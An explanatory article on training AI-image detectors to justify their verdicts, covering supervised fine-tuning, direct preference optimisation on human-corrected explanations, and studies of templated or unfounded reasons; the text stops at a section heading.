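# Preference Optimisation from Human Corrections of Model Explanations

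## How a model is trained to explain its verdicts

Preference optimisation from human corrections improves the reasons a model gives for its decisions. It applies to explaining detectors, which are models that give a verdict on an input, such as "this image is AI-generated", and a written explanation of it. People read the explanations and point out what is wrong or missing, which leads to a corrected version. Further training then makes the corrected version more probable relative to the original. This training usually uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2023 as a simpler way to fit language models to human choices.

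### A detector that lists its reasons

Researchers have tried this in the detection of AI-generated images, for example. *AIGI-Holmes* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector of the same name that answers the question "Is this image real/fake?" in several sentences. For a picture of a man in a suit sitting on a pink piggy bank, the output begins "This is a fake image", describes the scene, and then lists the reasons for the verdict: each hand has more than five fingers, and some fingers are unusually long or misshapen. For a picture of a candle burning in a closed jar, the reason given is that the flame would use up the oxygen and go out.

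Most detectors return only a label or a score, which can make a disputed verdict hard to check. In 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact ran politicians' photographs through Google's SynthID Detector, which classed five as made or edited with AI, although the people who had posted them insisted they were genuine. SynthID looks for an invisible watermark, so nobody could settle the dispute by looking at the photographs, and Full Fact had to ask the politicians' offices. Google later changed the tool, which now gives "Unsure" for all five. An explanation such as "six fingers on the left hand" is easier to check because anyone can count the fingers in the photograph.

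Detector researchers make much the same argument. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, write that journalists, moderators and users need to know why a detector flagged an image, and that people cannot verify the verdicts of most existing detectors. *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench* (2025) adds that a detector that gives no reasons is less trustworthy and less persuasive. Trustworthiness and persuasiveness are different, since a false reason can persuade as well as a true one.

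Some researchers also hope that writing explanations improves the verdicts themselves. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) cites FakeVLM, a detector trained on about 104,000 AI-generated images with descriptions of their visible flaws. Replacing its plain classifier with free text raised its score on LOKI, a test of synthetic-media detection, by 2.7 percentage points. However, Giakoumoglou and colleagues find that detectors of this kind are generally worse at detection than specialist vision models. Both findings can be true, since explanations may help a language model classify images even if a language model is the wrong choice of classifier.

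### From pixels to token probabilities

AIGI-Holmes is a multimodal language model, meaning it takes images as well as text. Its design extends LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues built by joining an existing visual encoder to an existing language model (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers. An image must also be turned into vectors before the model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which a visual encoder cuts the picture into small squares, for instance 16 pixels by 16, and turns each square into a vector. A picture 224 pixels wide and high yields 196 vectors. The encoder then adjusts each vector using the others, so that the vector for a fingertip also carries information about the hand around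 it. LLaVA then multiplies these vectors by a learned matrix to give them the same length as the word vectors. The language model then processes a single sequence containing the picture, the question, and the answer so far.

For that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the computation again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

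$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

Here $x$ is the input (image and question), $y$ is the answer, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before that position. $\pi$ is the model, for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The product of the token probabilities gets small quickly. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each has a total probability of about two in ten billion, so the training formulas add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities.

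The model generates its verdict in the same way as any other token. Zhou and colleagues measure detection accuracy from the probabilities that their model assigns to "real" and "fake" at the verdict's position. Because the verdict comes first, the model generates every word of the explanation with a statement such as "This is a fake image" already in its input. The formula does not require the explanation to name whatever made "fake" probable.

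### Fine-tuning on example explanations

The standard way to get explanations out of such a model is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers collect inputs with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. If $y^*$ is the example answer for input $x$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is the negative log-likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

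A token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.303. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same loss developers use in pretraining, except that here the data are different and the question's tokens are left out, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them.

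The loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the exact words of the example, in their exact order. If the example reads "the left hand has six fingers", the loss at the position of "six" depends only on the probability of that word. It is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "extra", which would be true, or to "five", which would be false. The examples also show only good answers, not mistakes to avoid. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models trained this way may repeat explanation templates without understanding what is wrong with the picture, so they add a stage of preference training.

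### From a choice between two answers to a loss

Preference training needs preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same input, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen answer (the winner) is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one (the loser) $y_l$. Developers normally apply this training after SFT. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

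Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The standard method had been reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can optimise the same objective with a single loss computed directly on the preference pairs.

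It starts from a model of how people choose, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Assume that each answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that the chance of one answer beating another grows with the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

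The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, and the derivation relies on this.

The next ingredient is the objective of RLHF. The model should produce answers with high reward without straying far from where it started. Its starting point is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the model as SFT left it. Let $\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which the logarithm of an answer's probability under a policy $\pi$ exceeds its value under the reference model. For each input, training seeks the policy that maximises

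$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) - \beta\, \Delta_\pi(y) \big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over answers drawn from $\pi$. The average of $\Delta_\pi(y)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

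The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the reference model with every answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is optimal because the objective equals a constant minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

A smaller $\beta$ shifts more probability to the answer with the higher reward. For example, two possible answers might each have probability 0.5 under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The better answer's probability then rises to 0.73 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.99995 with $\beta = 0.1$.

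Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So an answer's reward is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference model. The constant depends only on the input, both answers in a pair share the input, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ therefore cancels. What remains is a probability of the human choice written entirely in terms of two language models. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

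$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l) \big)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. At the first step the model and its reference copy are identical, so $\Delta_{\pi_\theta}$ equals 0 for both answers, and the loss for every pair is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log \tfrac{1}{2} = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Zhou and colleagues used, the bracket comes to $0.1 \times (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139$ and the loss drops to 0.626. The loss is steepest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly, so those pairs change the parameters most.

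The original DPO experiments covered film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and short dialogues, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the summarisation test, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method. Later comparisons have favoured reinforcement learning. Lambert, whose book is current to September 2026, puts DPO slightly behind but says leading models still use it widely because it is simple. He considers the choice of algorithm much less important than the data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which covers work up to September 2025, reports that DPO needs two models in memory, while classic RLHF needs four. It also finds DPO more sensitive to wrongly labelled pairs and weaker on inputs unlike its training data, and recommends it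 for well-defined tasks in which the better answer is clear.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies preference training on a fixed dataset as, in most cases, reshaping behaviour the model can already produce. If that holds for detectors that explain their verdicts, DPO on human corrections should be better at getting a model to mention a flaw that its visual encoder already picks up than at getting it to pick up a new one.

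### Correction pairs

In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the model writes both answers and a person picks the better one. A correction pair is also a preference pair, but the model writes only the rejected answer, and the chosen answer is a corrected version of it.

For example, a detector might give the right verdict on a street scene, with two reasons. A reviewer counts five fingers on a hand in the picture, so the first reason, which gives a different number, is false. The second, about a shop sign, is true. The reviewer then edits the explanation to fix the error and add a shadow that the model left out.

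| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Input $x$ | The street scene and the question whether it is real or fake |
| Rejected answer $y_l$ | "This is a fake image. The man's left hand has six fingers, and the lettering on the shop sign is garbled." |
| Chosen answer $y_w$ | "This is a fake image. The lettering on the shop sign is garbled, and the lamp post casts its shadow towards the sun." |

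The reviewer does not have to rewrite the explanation. For AIGI-Holmes, people wrote suggestions and a separate language model worked them into the text. Whether a person or a model does the rewriting, nobody has compared the two finished explanations. The edited one is labelled "chosen" because it is assumed to be better than the original. If the reviewer miscounted the fingers, the pair would train the model towards the mistake just as strongly, because the loss does not depend on whether the explanation matches the picture.

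The reference model matters more here than in an ordinary preference pair. A model's own output is usually quite probable under that model, and a text that someone else has edited may be much less so. Suppose the log-probability is −20 for the original explanation and −35 for the correction. The loss still starts at 0.693, because it depends only on how far each value has moved from its value under the reference model. If training moves the two values to −25 and −30, the loss falls to 0.313 with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the original is still about 150 times as probable as the correction.

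## Why fine-tuning on written explanations yields stock and unfounded reasons

Correction pairs are worth collecting only if a model's explanations still need correcting after supervised fine-tuning. These explanations can be templated, repeating stock reasons with little regard to the particular picture, or unfounded, citing evidence that the picture does not contain. The two faults often occur together, but either can occur alone.

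Suppose a detector correctly labels as fake a picture of a woman pouring coffee in a café. Her skin is very smooth, both her hands have five fingers, the shadows fall where they should, and one word on the menu board contains a letter that belongs to no alphabet. The detector might give any of these reasons:

| | True of the picture | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Templated** | "The skin looks overly smooth." | "The shadows do not match the light source." |
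| **Specific** | "The second word on the menu board contains a letter that does not exist." | "The hand holding the jug has six fingers." |

The remark about skin is true but of little use if the model writes it about nearly every portrait. The remark about the jug is specific to this picture, but it is false.

A reader can catch the six-finger claim by counting, but can recognise a template only by seeing the same reason given for many different pictures. If $v$ is the verdict and $e$ the explanation, a model's explanations are templated to the extent that $\pi_\theta(e \mid x, v)$ stays the same when another picture with the same verdict replaces $x$. Neither definition covers faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reports what actually produced the verdict.

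### Few of the tokens depend on the picture

The SFT loss gives every token in an example the same weight. If an explanation has 200 tokens and 10 of them carry evidence specific to the picture, such as "six" or "menu board", that evidence gets 5% of the weight. The rest goes to the opening sentence, headings, connecting phrases and general remarks about AI-generated images.

Suppose the model starts by giving every token a probability of 0.1. The loss is then 460.5, of which the 10 evidence tokens contribute 23.0. If training then raises the probability of the 190 standard tokens to 0.99 and leaves the evidence tokens at 0.1, the loss falls by about 95%, to 24.9, although the model has learned nothing about any particular picture.

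The 10 evidence tokens now make up 92% of the remaining loss, so further training would mostly improve the model's predictions of them. Equal weighting explains why the model learns the standard text first, and why a low average loss is a poor measure of the quality of the reasons. It causes lasting templates only if training stops early or the model cannot work out the remaining tokens from the picture. The second condition can easily hold, because of how developers obtain their examples and what the visual encoder misses.

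### Annotators who already know the verdict

Writing tens of thousands of explanations by hand is expensive, so developers often generate them with other multimodal models. In label-conditioned annotation, developers give the annotator the verdict first, and it then generates reasons for that verdict.

Zhou and colleagues did this for 45,000 images, using four openly available models with 72 to 124 billion parameters. For each fake image, they told the annotator model that the image was AI-generated and prompted it to find clues to that. The prompt lists thirteen angles to consider: line segments, edges, texture, distortion, overall hue, clarity, perspective, shadows, text, physical laws, faces, body structure and common sense. The answer must open with "This is a fake image" and end with a numbered list of reasons. The prompt calls for relevant clues and warns against vague ones, but the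 required format gives the model no way to report that it found none.

In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people searched AI-generated images for visible flaws in three successive rounds, with a different person each time, and still marked no flaw on some of them. An annotator model that must give reasons for such an image can only cite flaws that are common in AI-generated images, and the thirteen angles suggest many. SFT then trains the detector to reproduce those reasons.

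Some of this material seems to persist in the finished detector. Under "faces", the prompt mentions features that lack the imperfections of real faces, and overly perfect makeup. In one example output that Zhou and colleagues print, the detector's reasons for calling a portrait of a woman fake include flawless skin and makeup with no smudges. It adds that such makeup is possible in real life but often a sign of AI generation. This is only one example, but it gives readers little evidence about this particular portrait.

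The researchers also told the annotator models that fake images were real and real ones fake, and collected the reasons the models gave. They wanted bad answers to use as the rejected ones in preference training. A list of reasons produced this way proves little, because the same models supplied reasons for either verdict on the same picture.

As a safeguard, the four models scored one another's annotations from 1 to 5, and Zhou and colleagues kept only those with the best scores. For another 20,000 images, specialised programs first picked out pictures with a known type of defect, and the annotation prompt then named the defect. For deformed bodies, the prompt also referred to a red box around the error. This left the models much less room for invention. For the other 45,000 images, the scoring works only if the models can spot the flaws.

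Xiao and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on this by showing them fake images and asking, for one type of flaw at a time, whether the image contained it. The F1-scores below, out of 100, combine the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws that the model reports.

| Type of flaw | GPT-4o | LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 9.3 | 32.9 | 29.9 |
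| Edges and shapes | 59.5 | 69.1 | 56.7 |
| Symbols and text | 91.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Colour | 0.0 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Object structure | 40.5 | 52.6 | 49.1 |
| Common sense | 32.3 | 17.1 | 19.2 |
| Physics | 9.1 | 12.2 | 12.0 |

GPT-4o is excellent at finding garbled text but worse than random answers at finding bad textures or colours. It also wrote much of the training text for earlier detectors of this kind. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT with Mistral-7B into AIGI-Holmes, and before this training the model hardly beats random answers on most types of flaw. None of their four annotators took part in the test, and current models may well do better. But if annotators and judges all miss the same texture flaws, their agreement about textures is very weak evidence that the explanations are right.

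### Guessing at what the encoder misses

Accurate examples can also produce unfounded explanations. Suppose 30% of the fake images show a hand with extra fingers, and the careful people who write the examples mention extra fingers in exactly those cases. Suppose also that the encoder cannot resolve hands. For instance, a hand might fill only one of the small squares into which the encoder cuts the picture, and produce much the same vector with five fingers or six.

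Let $q$ be the probability that the model mentions extra fingers. Because the vectors carry no information about fingers, $q$ has to be the same for every fake image. The average loss on this part of the text is

$$L(q) = -0.3 \log q - 0.7 \log(1-q)$$

Its derivative, $-0.3/q + 0.7/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.3$, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611. Never mentioning fingers would be far worse, since the loss grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. So the model with the lowest loss mentions extra fingers in 30% of its answers, whatever the hands look like:

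| | Answer mentions extra fingers | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Image has extra fingers (30%) | 9% | 21% |
| Image has normal hands (70%) | 21% | 49% |

The model's answers describe a nonexistent flaw in 21% of cases and omit a real one in another 21%. Its claims about extra fingers are false 70% of the time. No model with this encoder could reach a lower loss, so these errors do not come from a fault in the training.

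The table assumes that the software draws each token at random according to its probability. Many systems instead always take the most probable token, so the same guess is repeated as a stock reason. Suppose the model has to name the main flaw, and the picture does not help it choose. If its probabilities are 0.4 for "lighting", 0.35 for "texture" and 0.25 for "hands", every explanation will begin with the lighting.

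This argument is usually traced to an April 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*. His example, as reported by The Decoder, was a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the fine-tuning data contains the answer "Solo" but the model did not learn it in its original training, fine-tuning teaches the model to answer even when it has not learned the answer. Examples should therefore match what the model has already learned, but the people who write them usually cannot tell what that is.

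Leo Gao had already published a more general version in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behaviour cloning is training a model to imitate demonstrations, and SFT is one form of it. Let $h$ be something that the demonstrator observed and the model cannot, such as the number of fingers. The best imitation is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a value of $h$ at random and then writing as if one had observed it. Once the model has written "six fingers", it may go on to describe how the sixth finger bends, in the confident tone of the people who wrote the examples. Detail in an explanation is therefore poor evidence that the flaw exists.

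### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested the argument mostly on short factual questions without images. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) comes closest to the case of the fingers. It proposes that a model fine-tuned on questions it cannot answer learns a "blind guess", which is the overall distribution of the answers to those questions, and falls back on it when it meets unfamiliar questions later. In experiments on a multiple-choice test and on trivia questions, the models' answers moved towards that distribution as the questions became less familiar. A detector that mentions extra fingers 30% of the time regardless of the picture would be making the same kind of blind guess.

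Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked whether such training also damages what a model already knows. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S knew, they ran a large set of questions, such as "Where is Paris located?", 170 times each with varying prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

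The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had picked up only a few unknown facts and they did no measurable harm. With longer training it learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula fitted the results well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

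Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and each $N$ is the number of facts of that kind the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy slightly more than learning the same number of known facts raised it. The most extreme case was a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts. Its accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training.

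The damage extended to types of question absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's view that the model learns a general habit of giving answers it has no basis for. But the wrong answers could also arise without such a habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which studies the effect separately for different types of knowledge and task, cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answer words become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

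Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between the explanations. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, learning 8,000 unknown facts lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by about 15 percentage points, while fine-tuning on known facts alone did not cause this drop. They then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names.

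Training on a million invented facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points when the facts used realistic names, but by at most 4 when they used codes. If the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, both should have done equal damage, because it knew nothing about either kind of name. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the loss grew step by step from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from interference, meaning that new facts overwrite similar old ones.

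This is strong evidence against a general habit being the main cause of forgetting. It doesn't affect the calculation about fingers, because Kaplan and colleagues counted errors only on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The finding of Kang and colleagues still applies when a detector writes about something its encoder never captured.

### An audit of three detectors

The most direct evidence on image detectors comes from X-AIGD, a dataset that Xiao and colleagues built for their study and published in January 2026. They captioned 4,000 real photographs and had 13 image generators each produce a matching fake for every caption. Twelve annotators then examined a subset of the fakes, outlined 18,202 visible flaws in 3,035 images, and sorted the flaws into the seven types in the table above. Three other people rated a sample of the marks and agreed with most of them,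 though a small proportion remained disputed.

The researchers used the dataset to examine three explaining detectors: FakeVLM, FakeReasoning and LEGION. The first two give a verdict, and neither does so very well:

| Detector | Real photographs judged correctly | Fake images judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM | 43.7% | 98.9% | 71.3% |
| FakeReasoning | 81.2% | 39.7% | 60.4% |

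FakeVLM called more than half of the real photographs fake. When a detector that always explains its verdict makes this mistake, it also gives reasons why a real photograph is fake, and some of those reasons are likely to be unfounded.

LEGION marks and describes flawed areas in an image without giving a verdict on whether the image is real. It reported at least one flaw in every image, including all the real photographs. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which contained only fake images and so gave it no examples where the correct output was to report no flaws. Its marks were also poor on the fake images. Only 29.1% of the area it marked overlapped with flaws that people had outlined, and it covered just 11.7% of the area of those flaws.

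The written explanations were often vague. Xiao and colleagues list phrases that recur in the output of FakeVLM and FakeReasoning, such as "inconsistent light source" and "lacks realistic detail". Others, such as "overly smooth", were right for some pictures but frequently wrong for others. FakeVLM gave almost the same reason for a picture of a woman behind a coffee bar and one of a rowing boat by a lake, that the image had "underlying characteristic inconsistencies in its features". In the first case, this came just after a statement that there were no obvious flaws. Label-conditioned annotation would produce roughly this kind of reason for a picture in which the annotator found nothing, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the phrases come from the models used to generate the training data.

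Some explanations did not match the picture. FakeReasoning described the same boat as resting on the shore, but its reason for calling the boat fake was that the boat was floating on the water without visible support. LEGION described hands that did not exist and called legible lettering distorted. Its descriptions also sometimes did not match the areas it had marked.

All the findings about wording are qualitative. Xiao and colleagues chose a handful of pictures to illustrate them and did not count how many explanations were vague or false. They give figures only for the verdicts and LEGION's marks, so the audit shows that these detectors give templated and unfounded explanations, but not how often.

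Other work does not make the frequency any clearer. Zhou and colleagues write that SFT models "may" copy explanation templates, but do not measure how often theirs did. In *HEDGE*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) state that multimodal detectors tend to rely on cues prone to hallucination, but they cite earlier studies for this and did not test it.

One small study, *Beyond Generation* (Salamon, Franqueira and Li, 2026), points the other way. It tested six general-purpose models, none of them fine-tuned as detectors, on ten portraits, five real and five AI-generated. Each model judged each portrait five times and explained its verdict. One of the researchers checked 288 of the explanations and found no invented flaws. The best model, GPT-5.2, gave a correct verdict with reasonable grounds in 45 of 48 cases.

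That result may mean that invented flaws come from fine-tuning rather than from multimodal models in general. But the study counted an explanation as a hallucination only if its verdict was correct, so the 81 explanations with wrong verdicts could not count, however poor their reasons. It is also easy to miss an occasional fault with ten pictures and one checker.

### Would better examples be enough?

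If the examples are to blame, developers could improve them and skip preference training. This would work for the false claims about fingers. If every example said that the hands were too small to judge, the model would learn to write that instead.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this on factual questions. In a dataset where half the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". After full training, the model answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 38.8% right. The replacement therefore reduced wrong answers from about 61% to 21% of all questions, and right answers only from 39% to 34%. Removing the unknown facts from the dataset also prevented most of the damage from long training.

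Kaplan and colleagues found another remedy within SFT. They penalised the model for moving away from the output probabilities of a frozen earlier copy of itself, much as DPO does with its reference model. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. The penalty addresses forgetting, but it gives the model no information about hands that the encoder cannot resolve.

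So the objection is right in principle, but acting on it is difficult because the developer must know what the detector can make out in each picture. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million runs of their model to sort a set of short-answer questions, and they say that long texts would need a different way of comparing answers. Leaving out everything doubtful can also lower a model's score. A model fine-tuned only on facts it already answered reliably scored 40.5% overall, against 43.6% for one fine-tuned on facts it answered correctly some of the time.

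More careful human annotation does not solve this and could even make guessing worse. The more small flaws an annotator notices, the more the encoder is likely to miss, and training a model to describe flaws it cannot detect encourages it to guess. LEGION learned from flaws that people had marked, and it still described hands that were not there. Xiao and colleagues also trained a general-purpose model on their own human annotations, using reinforcement learning. Its score for locating garbled text rose from 18.8 to 31.5, but its scores for the other six types of flaw stayed below 4. They call the experiment preliminary and attribute the limited gains to how little the model could detect before this training.

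Corrections avoid part of the problem because they start from the detector's own explanation. A reviewer who reads "six fingers" but counts five can delete the claim without knowing anything about the encoder.

But corrections cannot supply missing information either. Zhou and colleagues asked their reviewers to remove false reasons and add missing ones. In the fingers example, a reviewer who does both perfectly will delete a false claim in 21% of answers and add a missing one in another 21%. The model cannot tell these images apart using the encoder's output, so the two kinds of pair push the model equally in opposite directions. If the pairs differ in nothing else, the DPO loss is lowest when the model stays the same, and it keeps mentioning extra fingers 30% of the time.

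The balance is easily upset because false claims are easier to notice than omissions. Suppose reviewers catch every false claim but only half of the omissions. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of mentioning extra fingers are multiplied by $(1/2)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is 1/1024, and the rate falls from 30% to about 0.04%. Training would normally stop well before this minimum, but the detector would still make fewer false claims about extra fingers by mentioning them less often, even in images where there really are six.

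## What the gap between model perception and human reasoning can mean

Zhou and colleagues collected corrections partly to "narrow the gap between model perception and human reasoning". That phrase can describe at least four gaps, and closing one may leave the others unchanged. Suppose a detector correctly labels a picture of a waving man as fake, and the man's left hand has six fingers.

| Gap | What it is | How it could look here |
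|---|---|---|
| Perception gap | The model cannot detect evidence that people see | The encoder produces the same vectors for six fingers as for five |
| Hidden-signal gap | The verdict depends on evidence that people cannot see | The verdict comes from tiny regularities between neighbouring pixels |
| Wording gap | The explanation differs from what people would write | The explanation mentions the lighting, while a person would mention the hand |
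| Faithfulness gap | The explanation differs from what produced the verdict | The explanation mentions the hand, but the verdict would be the same with a normal hand |

A reviewer who has only the picture and the explanation can see the wording gap directly, but the other three gaps depend on what happens inside the model.

### Evidence that only one side can detect

The perception gap is partly due to resolution. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model in which each image vector covers 28 by 28 pixels. The paper's detector did very badly on small images and much better when the same images were enlarged. Enlarging an image adds no information, so the evidence was already in the small images, but the squares were too coarse for the model to pick it up.

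The hidden-signal gap comes from the way image generators work. Many of them first produce a small grid of numbers and then enlarge it, which is called upsampling. The simplest method copies each value into a block of two by two. Later layers change the values, but they apply the same operation everywhere in the picture, so neighbouring pixels stay related in regular ways. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, capture these relations by subtracting one pixel in each block from all four:

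$$(w_1, w_2, w_3, w_4) \;\rightarrow\; (0,\; w_2 - w_1,\; w_3 - w_1,\; w_4 - w_1)$$

A block from a photograph might have brightness values of 120, 123, 118 and 121. Subtracting the first value from each gives 0, 3, −2 and 1, whereas a block copied from a single value gives four zeros. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, nobody would notice the difference between the two blocks.

Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on these numbers, using photographs and images of cars, cats, chairs and horses from a single generator, ProGAN. The classifier beat earlier detectors by 11.6% on images from 28 generators. AIGI-Holmes contains a component of this kind, and that component's score also counts towards the final verdict. Some of its verdicts may therefore depend on signals that no reviewer could confirm or correct.

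Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, compared what people and detectors use in the same pictures. They showed 52 AI-generated images to 100 people, who clicked on one or two points that looked artificial and wrote down why. The researchers turned the clicks into a map of each image. They also trained four detectors that output only a label, and applied 16 methods for producing heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most for a detector's output. They then measured the overlap between the two kinds of map by cosine similarity:

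$$S(H, M) = \frac{\sum_i H_i M_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i H_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i M_i^2}}$$

Here $H_i$ and $M_i$ are the values of the human map and the heat map at pixel $i$. The result is 1 if the maps have the same pattern and 0 if they have no highlighted pixel in common. Poletti and colleagues sorted the clicks by the written reason and report the best score that any combination of detector and method achieved. These are some of the twelve categories:

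| Reason people gave | Best similarity |
|---|---|
| Odd behaviour by a famous person | 0.43 |
| Texture and details | 0.38 |
| Shape and appearance | 0.38 |
| Perspective and lights | 0.29 |
| Absence of physics | 0.25 |
| Nonsense text | 0.22 |
| Background | 0.18 |

Poletti and colleagues conclude that detectors combine many low-level features instead of picking out the single concepts that people name. They expect this to make it hard to train detectors on written explanations that match what people look for.

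The low scores fit that account, but part of the explanation may be simpler. A map for one reason contains fewer clicks than a map for all reasons, and sparse maps tend to overlap less with any other map. When the researchers pooled the reasons into two broad groups, the scores rose to 0.46 and 0.47. They also report no score for how well one group of people would match another, which would show how much agreement to expect.

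The heat maps are also uncertain evidence. Different methods sometimes gave very different maps for the same detector, so they cannot all accurately show what it used. Even a perfect overlap between a map and a person's clicks would show only that both picked out the same location. A person may click on a hand because it has six fingers, while the detector responds to the texture of the skin there. The study indicates that a hidden-signal gap is likely in ordinary detectors, but it cannot measure the gap's size.

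### Plausible, faithful and founded explanations

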